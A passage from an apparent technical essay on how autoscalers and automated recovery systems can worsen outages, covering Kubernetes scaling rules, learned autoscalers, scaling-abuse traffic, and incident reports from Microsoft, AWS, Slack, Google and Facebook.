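When some servers provide no readings, the Kubernetes autoscaler assumes they are exactly on target if it is about to remove servers, and idle if it is about to add them, which makes either change smaller. This doesn't help when a server is waiting for its database, because the server still reports an accurate reading. The five-minute rule for removals ignores a short dip, but if the dip lasts longer, the default settings let the autoscaler drop to the owner's minimum in one step.

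An autoscaler can also fail to add capacity that is needed. When several programs run together as one unit, Kubernetes by default adds up their processor use, so the total can look normal even though one of them is badly overloaded.

### When more servers do not help

DZone, a website for programmers, gives an invented but realistic example of a bottleneck outside the servers being scaled. A database accepts at most 300 connections and each server needs 15, so it can support 20 servers. Traffic jumps, processor use passes 75%, and the autoscaler adds 30 servers to the 15 already running. Together they need 675 connections, but only 75 were free, enough for five of the new servers. The other 25 can't serve anybody, so they fail their health checks, the system terminates them, and the cycle repeats.

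In the equation, *K* is positive when extra servers reduce the error and zero when they have no effect. If they slow the database for everyone, *K* is negative, and the error grows even without a delay.

Autoscalers that measure response time are especially prone to overshooting. Suppose an overloaded database makes responses take twice as long as the target. The autoscaler doubles the number of servers, but responses get no faster, so it doubles the number again. By default, Kubernetes allows a doubling every 15 seconds, up to the maximum that the owner has set. A gentler correction would only slow this growth, because adding servers doesn't relieve the database.

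### Controllers that undo each other's work

Two autoscalers that are each stable alone can be unstable together. In the simplest case, both set the number of servers for the same service. If one calculates from processor use that 15 servers are needed, and the other calculates from queue length that 8 are needed, each will keep reversing the other's last change. A single Kubernetes autoscaler that uses several measurements avoids this by taking the largest result, but two separate autoscalers have no shared rule for choosing between their results.

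The conflict is harder to notice when the controllers adjust different things. In Kubernetes, the horizontal autoscaler changes the number of servers, and the vertical autoscaler changes how much processor time each server reserves, based on past use. *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* (2025) points out that these mechanisms run as largely independent control loops. But the horizontal autoscaler calculates processor use as a percentage of the reservation, so the vertical autoscaler can change that percentage even when traffic stays the same.

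Suppose 15 servers each reserve one processor and use 0.6 of it, which matches the horizontal autoscaler's 60% target. The vertical autoscaler trims each reservation to 0.69, leaving a margin of 15% above actual use. The same use is now 87% of the reservation, so the horizontal autoscaler raises the number of servers to 22. Each server then has less to do, so the vertical autoscaler trims the reservations again, and the horizontal autoscaler raises the number to 32. Traffic hasn't changed, but if each server needs 15 database connections, as in DZone's example, the service now needs 480.

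### What learned autoscalers learn

Delay causes much of the trouble, so forecasting is an obvious remedy. A forecasting model learns the usual shape of a service's traffic, such as the weekday morning rise. Amazon's predictive autoscaler learns from up to 14 days of history and forecasts the next 48 hours, updating every six hours, according to the Barking Iguana blog's guide *Auto-Scaling for Planned and Surprise Spikes*. By default the forecast can only add servers, and an ordinary reactive rule decides when to remove them, so a forecast that is too low can't remove capacity by itself. *AHPA* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in use at Alibaba Cloud that plans the number of servers by combining a traffic forecast with a trained model of the service's performance.

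In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually chooses high-scoring actions more often. *VERA* (2026), which applies the method to memory, gives the usual reason for using it: each scaling action affects the conditions for the next decision, so the program should learn to account for later effects as well as immediate ones.

The designer of an autoscaler still has to decide what its score rewards. Khilji and colleagues examined an autoscaler that Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini published in 2019. Its score weighted meeting the service's performance goal at 90%, the cost of servers at 9% and the number of changes at 1%. In ordinary conditions it made about 1,500 changes per test window, while a simple threshold autoscaler made 56. The difference barely affected the score, although on a real service every change can mean a server with a cold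 cache.

Outages are a problem for all these methods because the training data contains so few of them. Two weeks of history from a healthy service probably contain none. During an outage, retries multiply the requests, cold caches make each request take more work, and new servers may not start, so the relation the model learned between traffic and servers no longer holds. The outage can also distort later forecasts. If users couldn't log in one Tuesday morning, the history shows low traffic for that time, and the model may predict too little traffic for later Tuesday mornings.

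Simulated training has the same gap. Khilji and colleagues note that current benchmarks leave out component failures and competition between programs for the same hardware. A program that keeps learning while it runs could adapt to an outage, but it learns by trying actions, and mistakes are likely to do more harm during an outage.

Fixed rules use no more information about outages, as the case of the waiting servers shows, but an engineer can work through that case on paper beforehand.

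Some designs therefore rely only partly on prediction. USENIX's *Techniques Netflix Uses to Weather Significant Demand Shifts*, the summary of a conference talk, describes a service whose load can change by orders of magnitude within minutes. Netflix adds servers ahead of expected demand, but it also relies on fast reactive autoscaling and load shedding (rejecting some requests). The learned controller in *Learning to Remember* (2026) adjusts the target in the Kubernetes rule and a limit on incoming requests but never sets the number of servers directly, so Kubernetes' own safeguards still apply. A badly chosen target could still leave the service short of servers, but it couldn't override the five-minute rule.

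### What recent evaluations measured

Khilji and colleagues retested three influential reinforcement-learning systems. Beforehand, they wrote down nine predictions that these systems would do worse than their comparison programs under outdated readings, more uneven workloads and tampered inputs. Seven of the predictions were wrong, but they found that much of this was because the comparison programs were weak.

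With ten-second-old readings, the Rossi autoscaler's cost was 965 units lower than the threshold autoscaler's, but only 23 units lower than the Kubernetes equivalent's. The Kubernetes equivalent had the lower cost in the other three conditions, including ordinary operation, and with a target of 60% or more it had the lower cost with old readings too. The Rossi autoscaler also depended on learning as it ran. A copy that had stopped learning had about three times the cost in ordinary conditions and did worse than the threshold autoscaler when readings were old. Learning worked better in Decima, which schedules data-processing jobs. It also outperformed a stronger comparison program, though its result with old readings reversed at one length of delay.

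These were simulations, but *ScaleBench* (Wang, Alam and Ullah, 2026) tested autoscalers on a small, real Kubernetes cluster. The cluster ran a model online shop made of ten programs and received 36 minutes of traffic patterned on Wikipedia's. The goal was to answer every request within half a second. Plain Kubernetes autoscaling missed the goal on 1.0% of requests with a 50% target and on 4.7% with an 80% target. PBScaler, which uses a trained model to predict whether a given number of servers will meet the goal, missed it on 29.5% of requests.

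PBScaler kept many servers running, but response times continued to spike, so the extra servers evidently weren't relieving whatever was slow. Wang and colleagues had retrained its model on the test cluster, so the problem wasn't that the model had been trained for a different one. But they tested only one application with one traffic pattern on two virtual machines, where extra copies of a program may have competed for the same processors. The result is a reason not to assume that learned autoscalers are better, but it's too narrow to show that they are generally worse.

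Neither evaluation made components fail. Park did inject faults, but used only the Kubernetes formulas. The claim that learned autoscalers will misjudge an outage therefore rests on the argument about training data, which I think is strong, rather than on measurements.

### Traffic that provokes wasteful scaling

An autoscaler responds to useless requests the same way it responds to useful ones. *Rethinking Denial-of-Service* (2025) describes attacks that exploit this by sending traffic that makes a service add servers, which raises the owner's bill even if the service never goes down. In Park's experiment, a flood of web requests raised the recommended number of servers by up to 50%, at an extra cost of about $241 a month. *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) adds that even a short attack can have a prolonged effect once it triggers scaling.

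Extra servers cause amplification, as defined earlier, if they use up something that real users need, such as database connections. Wasted money alone doesn't count, because users lose nothing.

The natural defence is to filter out hostile traffic before it affects the reading. *SPARK* (2026) does this and found that it reduced scaling caused by attacks, although the forecasting part of the design was not yet fully implemented. When the trained classifier in *Automatic Adjustment* detects an attack, the system lowers the maximum number of ordinary web servers from five to one and diverts the suspect requests elsewhere. If the classifier mistook a genuine surge for an attack, this would remove up to four fifths of the capacity just when users needed it.

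## Incident reports: the Microsoft 365 outage of 2026 and the AWS outage of 2025

Microsoft and Amazon have each published a detailed account of a recent outage in which automated recovery took working servers out of service. The accounts give times for most of the important steps, so we can distinguish what the software did by itself from what engineers did. All times here are in UTC.

### Microsoft 365, 12 and 13 November 2026

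Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes document software, Exchange Online for email, and Teams for chats and meetings. Users reach Exchange Online and Teams through a *gateway*, a large group of servers that passes each connection to the right service. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft runs two gateway systems and built them differently, so that many services can move to one if the other fails.

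The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, and most Exchange Online users could not open their mailboxes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries. British hospitals cancelled some operations, and some staff went back to paper records. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion.

The defect that caused the outage was in a fix that Microsoft began installing on its gateway servers in July 2026. The fix made tasks inside one process compete for a *lock*, a device that lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. Work stalls while tasks wait for a lock, a problem known as lock contention, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. The waits are short under a light load, but under a heavy one connections arrive faster than the lock can let them through,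 and the server runs out of processor time and memory. The problem is worse on machines with more processor cores, presumably because more tasks run at once and compete for the lock. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because they ran mostly on older machines with fewer cores and used different traffic. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

Two further changes brought the gateway closer to its limit. At 01:07 on 12 November, a routing fault in the eastern United States made Teams connections time out, and software moved Teams traffic to the gateway that also served Exchange Online. That gateway already had nearly 14% of its capacity out of service. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* attributes these details to Microsoft's final report. Microsoft says the missing capacity alone would not have caused an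 outage. If the load was spread evenly, each remaining server had about 16% more work, not counting the Teams traffic.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the gateway shared with Exchange Online | Software |
| 12 Nov, 16:20 | Gateway servers stop responding at peak North American traffic, and their requests go to the remaining servers | Software |
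| Within two hours | More than 80% of gateway servers are unresponsive | Software |
| 12 Nov, 19:20 | Microsoft concludes that the cause is missing servers, not a rise in traffic | Engineers |
| 13 Nov, 07:20 | An update reverses the July change on part of the gateway | Engineers |
| 13 Nov, 16:10 | The impact on users ends | |
| 14 Nov, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved | Engineers |

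At 16:20, late morning in New York, offices across North America were at work. The first servers to hit the defect stopped responding, and the traffic-management software sent their requests to the others, as it should when a few machines fail. Each transfer raised the load on servers with the same defect, so they stopped too. The earlier rerouting arithmetic predicts this collapse when servers share a weakness.

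Microsoft designed the gateway as thousands of *capacity units*, divided by region to keep a failure in one region from spreading to others, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは* (2026). This isolation failed, which Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who first explained the outage in public, attributed to "a separate issue" that he did not describe. In its final report, Microsoft says traffic moved to other regions once North America had no capacity left.

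Sending overflow abroad is reasonable if other regions have spare capacity. It was past one in the morning in Tokyo, so servers in Asia probably did. But they also had the July fix, and enough redirected traffic could trigger the same defect there. Keeping traffic strictly within each region would have left North American users without email while service continued elsewhere.

### What Microsoft's engineers tried

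Engineers first had to work out why the load was so high. According to Albeu's *Probleme të përhapura në Microsoft 365*, Microsoft initially announced that it was redistributing connection traffic across its global network to relieve the affected regions. The traffic-management software was already doing much the same thing. By 19:20 the engineers knew that the load came from servers that had dropped out. They paused all software deployments, steered traffic away from the failing machines and restarted them.

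Restarted servers stopped responding again once they began taking traffic, according to GeekWeek's *Microsoft rozkłada ręce. Awaria paraliżuje kolejne usługi*. Each server still had the defect and immediately received a burst of connections that had been waiting for an available server. Microsoft's automated recovery processes did not help, because the company had not built them for so broad a failure, iTnews reports.

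The engineers also tried a different way of checking whether servers were healthy. Business Today's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as recovery efforts falter* lists this among several measures that brought less relief than Microsoft had hoped. They then restricted some types of traffic in certain locations and rebuilt some servers with an earlier software configuration to see whether those would stay up. On 13 November Microsoft told customers through its status account that its changes were "not taking as expected", as Hindustan Times' *Microsoft working on ‘alternate workstreams’ as outage fix fails* reports.

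Reversing the July change was slow. A normal rollback helps when the newest version is at fault, but this defect had been in place for months. Neither a rollback nor Microsoft's switches for turning off features could remove it quickly, so the engineers had to write a new update that restored the old connection code.

Engineers installed the update on each server in five steps, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). They took the server out of service, restarted it to clear the failed state, applied the update, restarted it again and returned it to the pool. They worked on large groups at once, in some cases more than half a region. They could do this because most of these servers were already doing no useful work, whereas in normal times nobody would take out half a region for an update.

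Some automated recovery and ordinary failover did help. Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office applications moved off the failing gateway and recovered early, and Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Exchange Online could not make the same move, but its mail system kept trying to deliver delayed messages, and Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours. These retries were spread over two days, unlike those of thousands of clients retrying every few seconds. Microsoft says that every queued business message eventually arrived, although some messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for over 30 days expired.

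### Trigger and amplification at Microsoft

The defect was a vulnerability in the gateway rather than the trigger, because it had been present since July. The missing capacity and the Teams traffic made the gateway more vulnerable. The trigger was the ordinary rise in traffic on a Thursday morning in North America. Redirected requests then spread the failure, and waiting connections kept it going by overwhelming every server that came back.

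How much rerouting amplified the outage depends on what would have happened if the traffic-management software had not moved requests away from failed servers. This is uncertain within North America, because the morning peak alone might have disabled many of these near-identical servers.

The case is much stronger for other regions. Most of Asia was asleep, and its servers had handled their daily peaks for months despite the defect. Without traffic from North America, they would almost certainly have kept working. The main doubt is whether automation sent all of that traffic. Microsoft attributes the shift between regions to its traffic management, but early in the outage it also announced a deliberate redistribution across its global network, so engineers may have ordered some of the shift and caused part of the amplification.

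The Teams failover fifteen hours earlier is harder to classify. Software detected a real fault and moved Teams to a working gateway, which helped Teams users but added load that contributed to the email outage the next morning. If the gateway would have survived the peak without Teams, the failover amplified a regional routing fault into a worldwide outage. Microsoft lists the move as one of several contributing factors, which doesn't establish whether the outage would have happened without it.

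### How Microsoft's explanation changed

Microsoft gave three explanations in eight days. It first said, in a post on X, that an earlier network capacity upgrade had introduced the problem and a recent network change had exposed it. Engineers began reversing a recent network configuration change. The preliminary report of 15 November, which Lamanna summarised the next day, traced the failure to the July fix instead. The final report followed on 20 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

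The two reports agree on the mechanism, but some of the details changed.

| | Preliminary account | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Why nearly 14% of capacity was out | An unrelated issue from the previous day | A routine rollout of the latest service version |
| Why Teams moved | A failover, as part of normal operations | A routing fault in the eastern US, which caused timeouts and an automatic failover |
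| Servers unresponsive at the worst point | Over 80% of the gateway's servers | Over 80% of the North American servers |
| Contributing factors | Three | Four, with peak North American demand added |

The new explanation for the missing capacity matters most because it describes a routine event. A company that releases software regularly must regularly take servers out of service to do so, whereas an unrelated issue would seem unlikely to recur. If a typical rollout removes a similar share of capacity, the gateway was often this short of servers.

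Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) describes the event as a coincidence of rare conditions. The final report supports that description less than the preliminary one did. Traffic peaks every working day, rollouts are routine, and Microsoft calls failovers between gateways normal. Only the defect was unusual, and it had been present for months before these ordinary events coincided.

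The change from all gateway servers to North American ones also affects the argument about amplification, because the final figure places the most severe collapse in the region where the failure began. The figure doesn't show how many servers the redirected traffic disabled in other regions, although users in Australia and Japan certainly lost service.

Microsoft has consistently said that AI was not involved. Its early denial, in its first post on X, is weak evidence because the same post gave an explanation of the cause that Microsoft later replaced. In its final report, after a proper investigation, Microsoft repeated the denial and ruled out AI tooling as a cause. This still rests on Microsoft's word, but a faulty lock and a rule that redirects requests away from unresponsive servers are enough to account for the failure, and neither requires a learned model or an AI agent.

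### AWS, 20 October 2025: an address record that deleted itself

The AWS outage also began with a hidden defect, this time in the automation. It started at 06:48 on 20 October (late evening on the 19th on the American west coast) and lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes. It affected a group of data centres in northern Virginia, AWS's largest region. Thousands of sites and apps crashed or worked badly, including Signal and Snapchat, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*.

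This account follows AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). DynamoDB is a database that AWS rents to customers and also uses for many of its own services. To reach it, a program looks up DynamoDB's name in *DNS*, the system that translates names into numeric network addresses. The addresses belong to load balancers, and the set of load balancers changes as AWS adds capacity or loses hardware, so software has to keep the DNS records up to date.

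One program, the DNS Planner, monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan that lists which ones to use and how much traffic to give each. Another, the DNS Enactor, applies the plans. AWS runs three Enactors independently in separate zones so that updates continue if one fails.

Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the one already in use. It then updates DynamoDB's endpoints (the named addresses that programs connect to) one by one. It tries again if another Enactor is updating the same endpoint. After it finishes, it deletes any plans much older than its own.

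Suppose the plans are numbered. Enactor A picked up plan 100 and confirmed that it was newer than plan 99. It then had unusual delays and had to retry several endpoints. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote twenty more plans, and Enactor B quickly applied plan 120 to every endpoint. As B began to delete old plans, A reached the region's main endpoint and overwrote plan 120 with plan 100. A's check was out of date by then, so it did not prevent this. B then deleted plan 100 because it was twenty versions old. The main endpoint was using that plan, so all its addresses disappeared.

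Engineers call this a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when two programs act in a particular order. Each update was a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so two Enactors could not leave an endpoint with a mixture of two plans. But an Enactor could still apply a plan that was not the newest.

Deleting the plan in use left the records in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply a new plan until people corrected it by hand. AWS had added extra Enactors to make the system more reliable. With only one Enactor, the race could not have happened, but the records would not have been updated if it stopped.

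| Time on 20 Oct (UTC) | What happened | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | DynamoDB's main regional endpoint loses all its addresses | Software |
| 07:38 | AWS traces the fault to DNS | Engineers |
| 08:15 | Temporary measures reconnect some internal services and repair tools | Engineers |
| 09:25 | The DNS records are complete again | Engineers |
| 09:25 | The lease manager starts renewing leases and becomes stuck | Software |
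| 11:14 | AWS limits incoming work and restarts parts of the lease manager | Engineers |
| 12:28 | All leases are in place, and a backlog of network updates starts to move | Software |
| 12:30 | Load balancers start to show connection errors as health checks fail | Software |
| 13:52 | Monitoring detects the load balancer problem, and engineers start work on it | Software, then engineers |
| 16:36 | AWS disables automatic failover for the load balancers | Engineers |
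| 17:36 | Network updates reach new machines at normal speed | |
| 20:50 | Virtual machines start and connect normally | |
| 21:09 | AWS re-enables automatic failover | Engineers |

### Congestive collapse when the database returned

EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. A control-plane program called the DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical servers that host them. It holds a *lease* on each server, a temporary record that the server is assigned to it, and confirms the lease every few minutes with a check that depends on DynamoDB.

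When DynamoDB became unreachable, those checks began to fail. Virtual machines already running continued as normal, but a physical server without a lease could not accept new virtual machines. Over the next two and a half hours, more and more leases expired.

DynamoDB came back at 09:25, and the manager began renewing leases across the region. There were so many that the attempts timed out before the manager could finish them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS describes the result as *congestive collapse*, in which a system is too overloaded to make progress on useful work. The theory section showed the same process with a queue of requests that clients had already abandoned.

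The failure was metastable because the manager's own retries kept the manager overloaded after the database had recovered. The length of the database outage probably mattered too, since an outage of a few minutes would have left far fewer leases to renew at once.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation, so its engineers worked carefully and tried several fixes. At 11:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager. The restarts emptied the queues, and lease renewals finished before timing out. By 12:28 every physical server in the region had a lease.

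Restarts worked at AWS but failed at Microsoft for at least two reasons. AWS had limited incoming work, while Microsoft's servers received waiting connections as soon as they came back online. The AWS lease manager also worked properly once its queue was empty, but a restarted Microsoft gateway server still had the July defect.

The lease manager's recovery then created a backlog in the next system, Network Manager. When a virtual machine starts, Network Manager distributes the settings that let it communicate with other machines and the internet. Network Manager now had to process hours of delayed changes as well as new ones. By 13:21 it was running late, so a virtual machine could start without a working network connection.

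This is close to the recovery cascade that Porter and Charapko described at Meta. The AWS account adds an example from a second company, in which one stage was worse for some users than the stage before it.

### Health checks that removed working servers

That next stage involved AWS's Network Load Balancer, whose separate health-check system was bringing new virtual machines into service before their network settings had arrived. Some checks then failed even though the load balancer's machines and the servers behind them were healthy.

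The next check often succeeded, so machines kept leaving DNS and returning, much like the servers in the Cloudsoft case. These changes added load to the health-check system until it slowed down, and its late results triggered automatic failover between zones. For load balancers that covered several zones, this took more capacity out of service. Connection errors increased only for applications that no longer had enough servers.

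A safeguard like Route 53's would not help much with this pattern, because it acts only when all the checks fail together, and these checks failed for only some machines.

At 16:36 engineers disabled the automatic failover. All the healthy machines returned to service, and AWS says this resolved the connection errors. Users were better off even though the fault that had caused the mistaken failovers was not fully fixed, because network settings did not reach new machines at normal speed until an hour later.

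This is the best evidence of amplification in either outage, because it comes close to an experiment. However, the delays may already have been shrinking by 16:36, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. AWS also dates the end of the load balancer disruption to 21:09, when it switched failover back on, although it credits switching failover off with ending the errors. Still, the timing fits the mechanism, and there is no obvious other explanation for why working machines came back as soon as engineers stopped the software from removing them.

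### Repair programs that depended on the broken service

Other AWS services had automation that depended on new virtual machines always being available. Redshift, a data-analysis service, replaces machines in a customer's cluster when the machines' login credentials expire. During the outage, the credentials expired and Redshift began replacing the machines, but EC2 couldn't start new ones. The clusters were stuck in a "modifying" state, and customers could not query them. Engineers intervened at 13:45 to stop the backlog from growing, and they restored the last clusters at 11:05 on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main outage ended.

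It's not certain that this was amplification, because machines with expired credentials might not have worked properly even if the software had left them alone. But the rule had no way to account for a shortage of replacements.

Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, had a similar problem. From 14:04, the failed load balancer checks caused software to terminate virtual machines that Lambda relied on. Removing a suspect server does little harm when it can be replaced in a minute, but EC2 was still impaired and replacement took hours. Until 18:27, parts of Lambda had too little capacity, and engineers held back less urgent work so that requests from waiting users could go first.

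AWS's customer support site moved to another region as designed, but a system that supplies account information then began to return invalid answers, which locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if it failed to answer, but the bypass did not cover invalid answers. Customers couldn't open or update support cases until 09:40, so they were locked out for almost the whole time DynamoDB was unavailable.

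### Trigger and amplification at AWS

The trigger was the loss of DynamoDB's addresses. The DNS software caused that loss by mistake, and it seems clearer to count the mistake as the start of the outage, because the software was not responding to a failure that users could feel. One could also treat the slow Enactor as the trigger, since the DNS software's duties include recovery: it steers traffic away from failed hardware. On that reading, the software turned a delay that would have harmed nobody into the loss of a database that much of the region depended on.

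Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 09:40, less than three hours after losing access, but about 80% of the outage's length came after that. Some of the later delay was ordinary catching up, and in some hours customers had trouble only when starting new machines, so the 80% is not a measure of the harm automation caused.

It is fairer to compare the collapsed lease manager with one that renewed leases at a sustainable pace than with one that did nothing. Doing nothing would have left EC2 no better off, because physical servers without leases could not take new virtual machines. Engineers imposed something like a sustainable pace at 11:14, and renewal took another hour and a quarter. If the manager had worked that way from 09:25, the leases might have been back by about 10:40 instead of 12:28. This estimate is rough because the pace of the real recovery also depended on how carefully the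 engineers handled the restarts.

In the simpler case of the load balancers, most of the affected machines would have kept serving users if the health-check system had not removed any.

AWS does not mention AI in its account. The Planner, the Enactors, the lease manager and the health checks appear in it as programs that follow fixed rules.

### What a company's own report can establish

Only the companies could have explained these mechanisms. Outsiders could see that DynamoDB's domain name no longer resolved to an address, or that Outlook would not load, but not that two Enactors were applying different plans. The reported times of automated steps are also probably reliable, because machines record them.

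Statements that embarrass the company also deserve some trust, because a company that wanted only to look competent would have left them out. For example, AWS admits that it had no recovery procedure for its lease manager, and Microsoft admits that it tested on the wrong hardware.

The order of human decisions is less certain. Mint's *What is ‘Code Red’ declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage* describes internal Microsoft memos that Reuters had seen. In one, Amanda Silver, a vice-president, wrote that responders had exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats and had struggled to keep track of hypotheses and decisions. Any timeline of what the engineers believed, and when, has to be reconstructed from that material.

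The same memo quotes Lamanna as telling colleagues that the failed component had experienced "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". The public explanation omits this and centres on one defect from July, but the remark suggests that the company had learned to tolerate a weakness in the component. The remark gives no detail about the earlier faults, so it can't show that they had the same cause.

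A company also chooses which questions to answer. The Pragmatic Engineer points out that AWS's summary, published three days after the outage, did not address why recovery took so long. The Register, a technology news site, suggested that it was because staff who knew the systems well had left Amazon. AWS's account neither confirms nor rules this out. It records that engineers tried several remedies on the lease manager before 11:14, but not what the remedies were or why they failed.

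Published incident reports are a selected sample of outages. AWS commits to publishing a summary when an issue has a broad and significant effect on customers, for example when a significant share of control-plane requests fail. An outage that failover contained in a few minutes would rarely qualify. The two detailed reports can therefore establish that automated recovery does harm in this way at two of the largest cloud companies, but they can't be used to estimate how often it prevents an outage.

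A narrative also cannot establish how much harm the automation added. That would take measurements, such as the number of successful connections each minute, along with the capacity that software had removed at each point. AWS presumably has those figures for the period around 16:36, when it turned failover off, but its summary doesn't include the number of failed connections or the amount of capacity that returned.

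## Incident reports: automation that acted on a wrong reading of the system

In October 2025, AWS's load balancers removed working servers because health checks failed for a reason unrelated to those servers. Other operators have reported similar errors. In each case a program took a measurement and acted on an assumption engineers had built into it, for example that an unreachable machine has failed. The assumption normally held but was wrong during the outage. The same few wrong assumptions occur in web servers, storage, networks and even electricity supply.

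### Low processor use during a network fault

Slack, the workplace messaging service, went down on 4 January 2021, the first working day of the year for most of its users. It rents AWS servers in several private networks, which AWS connects through transit gateways. After the holidays, Slack's apps had little stored data, so they downloaded more than usual when they first connected. AWS is supposed to enlarge the gateways automatically as traffic grows, but according to Slack's report, it did so too slowly and one gateway began to drop data.

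Slack's autoscaler added or removed web servers based on processor use and the share of worker threads in use. A worker thread is the part of a web server that handles one request at a time. As data went missing, the threads spent longer waiting for other systems to answer, so processor use fell while more threads were in use. The autoscaler first responded to the drop in processor use by removing web servers. Very soon afterwards, it responded to the rise in thread use and tried to add 1,200 servers between 7:01 and 7:15 a.m. Pacific time.

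The second decision, to add servers, was in the right direction because Slack needed more of them than usual while its network was slow. But a program called provision-service has to configure and test every new server, and it was using the same faulty network. It also hit a limit on open files and exceeded an AWS quota. Most of the new servers never became ready, but they still counted towards the group's maximum size, so the autoscaler soon couldn't add any more. Meanwhile, Slack's health automation was trying to replace servers that couldn't reach backend systems, although the network was at fault.

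Engineers had lost their monitoring dashboards, which depended on the gateways. Several had logged in directly to web servers to investigate, and the autoscaler cut them off when it removed those machines. The engineers stopped the autoscaler from removing servers, repaired provision-service by about 8:15 and had enough working servers an hour later. A setting in Slack's load balancers, similar to Route 53's, helped by sending requests to every server when many failed their health checks. AWS engineers enlarged the gateway by hand, and the network was back to normal by 10:40.

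The removals were probably not the main cause of the outage. Slack has a small peak of traffic every half hour, when reminders go out, and the 7:00 peak was enough to overwhelm the web servers while the network was losing data. Slack describes the removals as moderate and doesn't say how many servers were removed. The request for so many new servers at once seems to have done more harm, because it disabled the only tool that could add capacity, and the tool stayed down for about an hour. If the autoscaler had requested fewer servers at a time, some of them might have entered service much sooner.

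### One repair, carried out by many machines at once

In Amazon's April 2011 disruption, storage machines tried to replace copies of data that still existed. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011), engineers upgrading the main storage network in one zone meant to move its traffic to a second router but moved it to a backup network with much less capacity. This cut many machines off from both networks at once.

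When only one replica becomes unreachable, it makes sense to treat it as dead, because waiting leaves the data with fewer copies. In this incident, though, engineers had already undone their mistake when the machines began searching for space for new replicas. AWS later changed the software to focus on reconnecting to the old replicas after a large interruption.

The searches then caused more failures. Machines that found no space searched again almost immediately, and a rare bug crashed machines that were closing many copying requests at the same time. Each crash left more data without a replica, which led to more searches. The crashes caused another 5% of the zone's storage volumes to get stuck.

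Engineers first protected the rest of the region, where the failing cluster was clogging the shared control plane. After about two hours they blocked requests to create new volumes in the affected zone, and when the trouble returned they cut the cluster off from the control plane. They found a way to stop the searches without also stopping communication that the machines needed only after nearly eleven hours. No further volumes were then at risk, but there was still no space for new copies of the stuck ones, so AWS had to physically bring in servers from elsewhere in the region. It restored most of the volumes the next day, but 0.07% of the zone's volumes could not be restored to a consistent state.

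Most of this loss counts as amplification, because the machines could probably have reconnected to most of their replicas if they had done nothing until the network returned.

An automated scaling job triggered the AWS outage of 7 December 2021. AWS (2021) does not say what the job had measured or whether its decision was wrong. AWS keeps basic services such as monitoring and internal DNS on a separate internal network, which a set of devices connects to the main one. When the job ran, a large number of programs on the internal network opened connections at once and overwhelmed those devices. Connections became slow, so the programs retried, which slowed the connections further. The programs were meant to wait longer after each failure, but a years-old defect in the code kept them from waiting long enough.

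Monitoring data passed through the same devices, so the engineers lost it immediately. Working from logs, they noticed DNS errors first and finished moving the DNS traffic to other routes about two hours after the start. This stopped the DNS errors but not the congestion. They then moved or switched off other heavy traffic and added equipment, and the devices recovered fully after almost seven hours. The work was slow partly because their tools for installing changes also ran on the congested network, and partly because they chose to be careful, since many customers' systems were still running and a careless change could have broken them.

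Customers couldn't open support cases for nearly all of that time, and AWS promised a new support system that would run in several regions. That is presumably the system that switched to another region as designed in October 2025 and then locked customers out.

The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 got worse in one region after engineers had dealt with the original fault. Google's Service Control program checks requests against quotas, the limits on how much each customer may use. On 29 May, Google added a new check with defective code, which did not run until a policy change two weeks later, according to passages of Google's report that Willison (2025) quotes. Service Control then crashed. Cyber Security News reports that Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and, within 40, deployed a switch that turned off the faulty code.

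Most regions recovered within two hours, according to Google's preliminary account, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database that holds the policies. Google's full report, reposted on Ventrata's status page, calls this a "herd effect". The copies should have waited for a random and increasingly long time before each retry, but Google had not built that in.

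Suppose 5,000 copies restart and the database can answer 500 requests per second. If they all send a request in the same second, most will time out and try again. If each one first waits for a random time of up to a minute, the database receives about 83 requests per second and can easily answer them all.

Engineers ended the overload by limiting how fast copies could restart and by sending some requests to other databases. Recovery in us-central1 took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The restarts did not make the outage worse than doing nothing would have, because a crashed program can't serve requests. Compared with a paced restart, though, they may have delayed the region's recovery by something like 40 minutes, if the smaller regions are a fair guide.

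### A local test that every server failed

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began with a mistaken command, and a rule for isolating faulty equipment then made the repair harder. The company's large data centres hold users' data, and smaller facilities closer to users run its DNS servers. A private network called the backbone connects them all (Facebook, 2021).

Each Facebook DNS server checks whether it can reach the data centres. If it can't, it withdraws its routes, meaning it stops announcing to other networks that they can reach Facebook's DNS addresses through it. This is useful when one facility has a bad connection, because lookups go to another facility instead.

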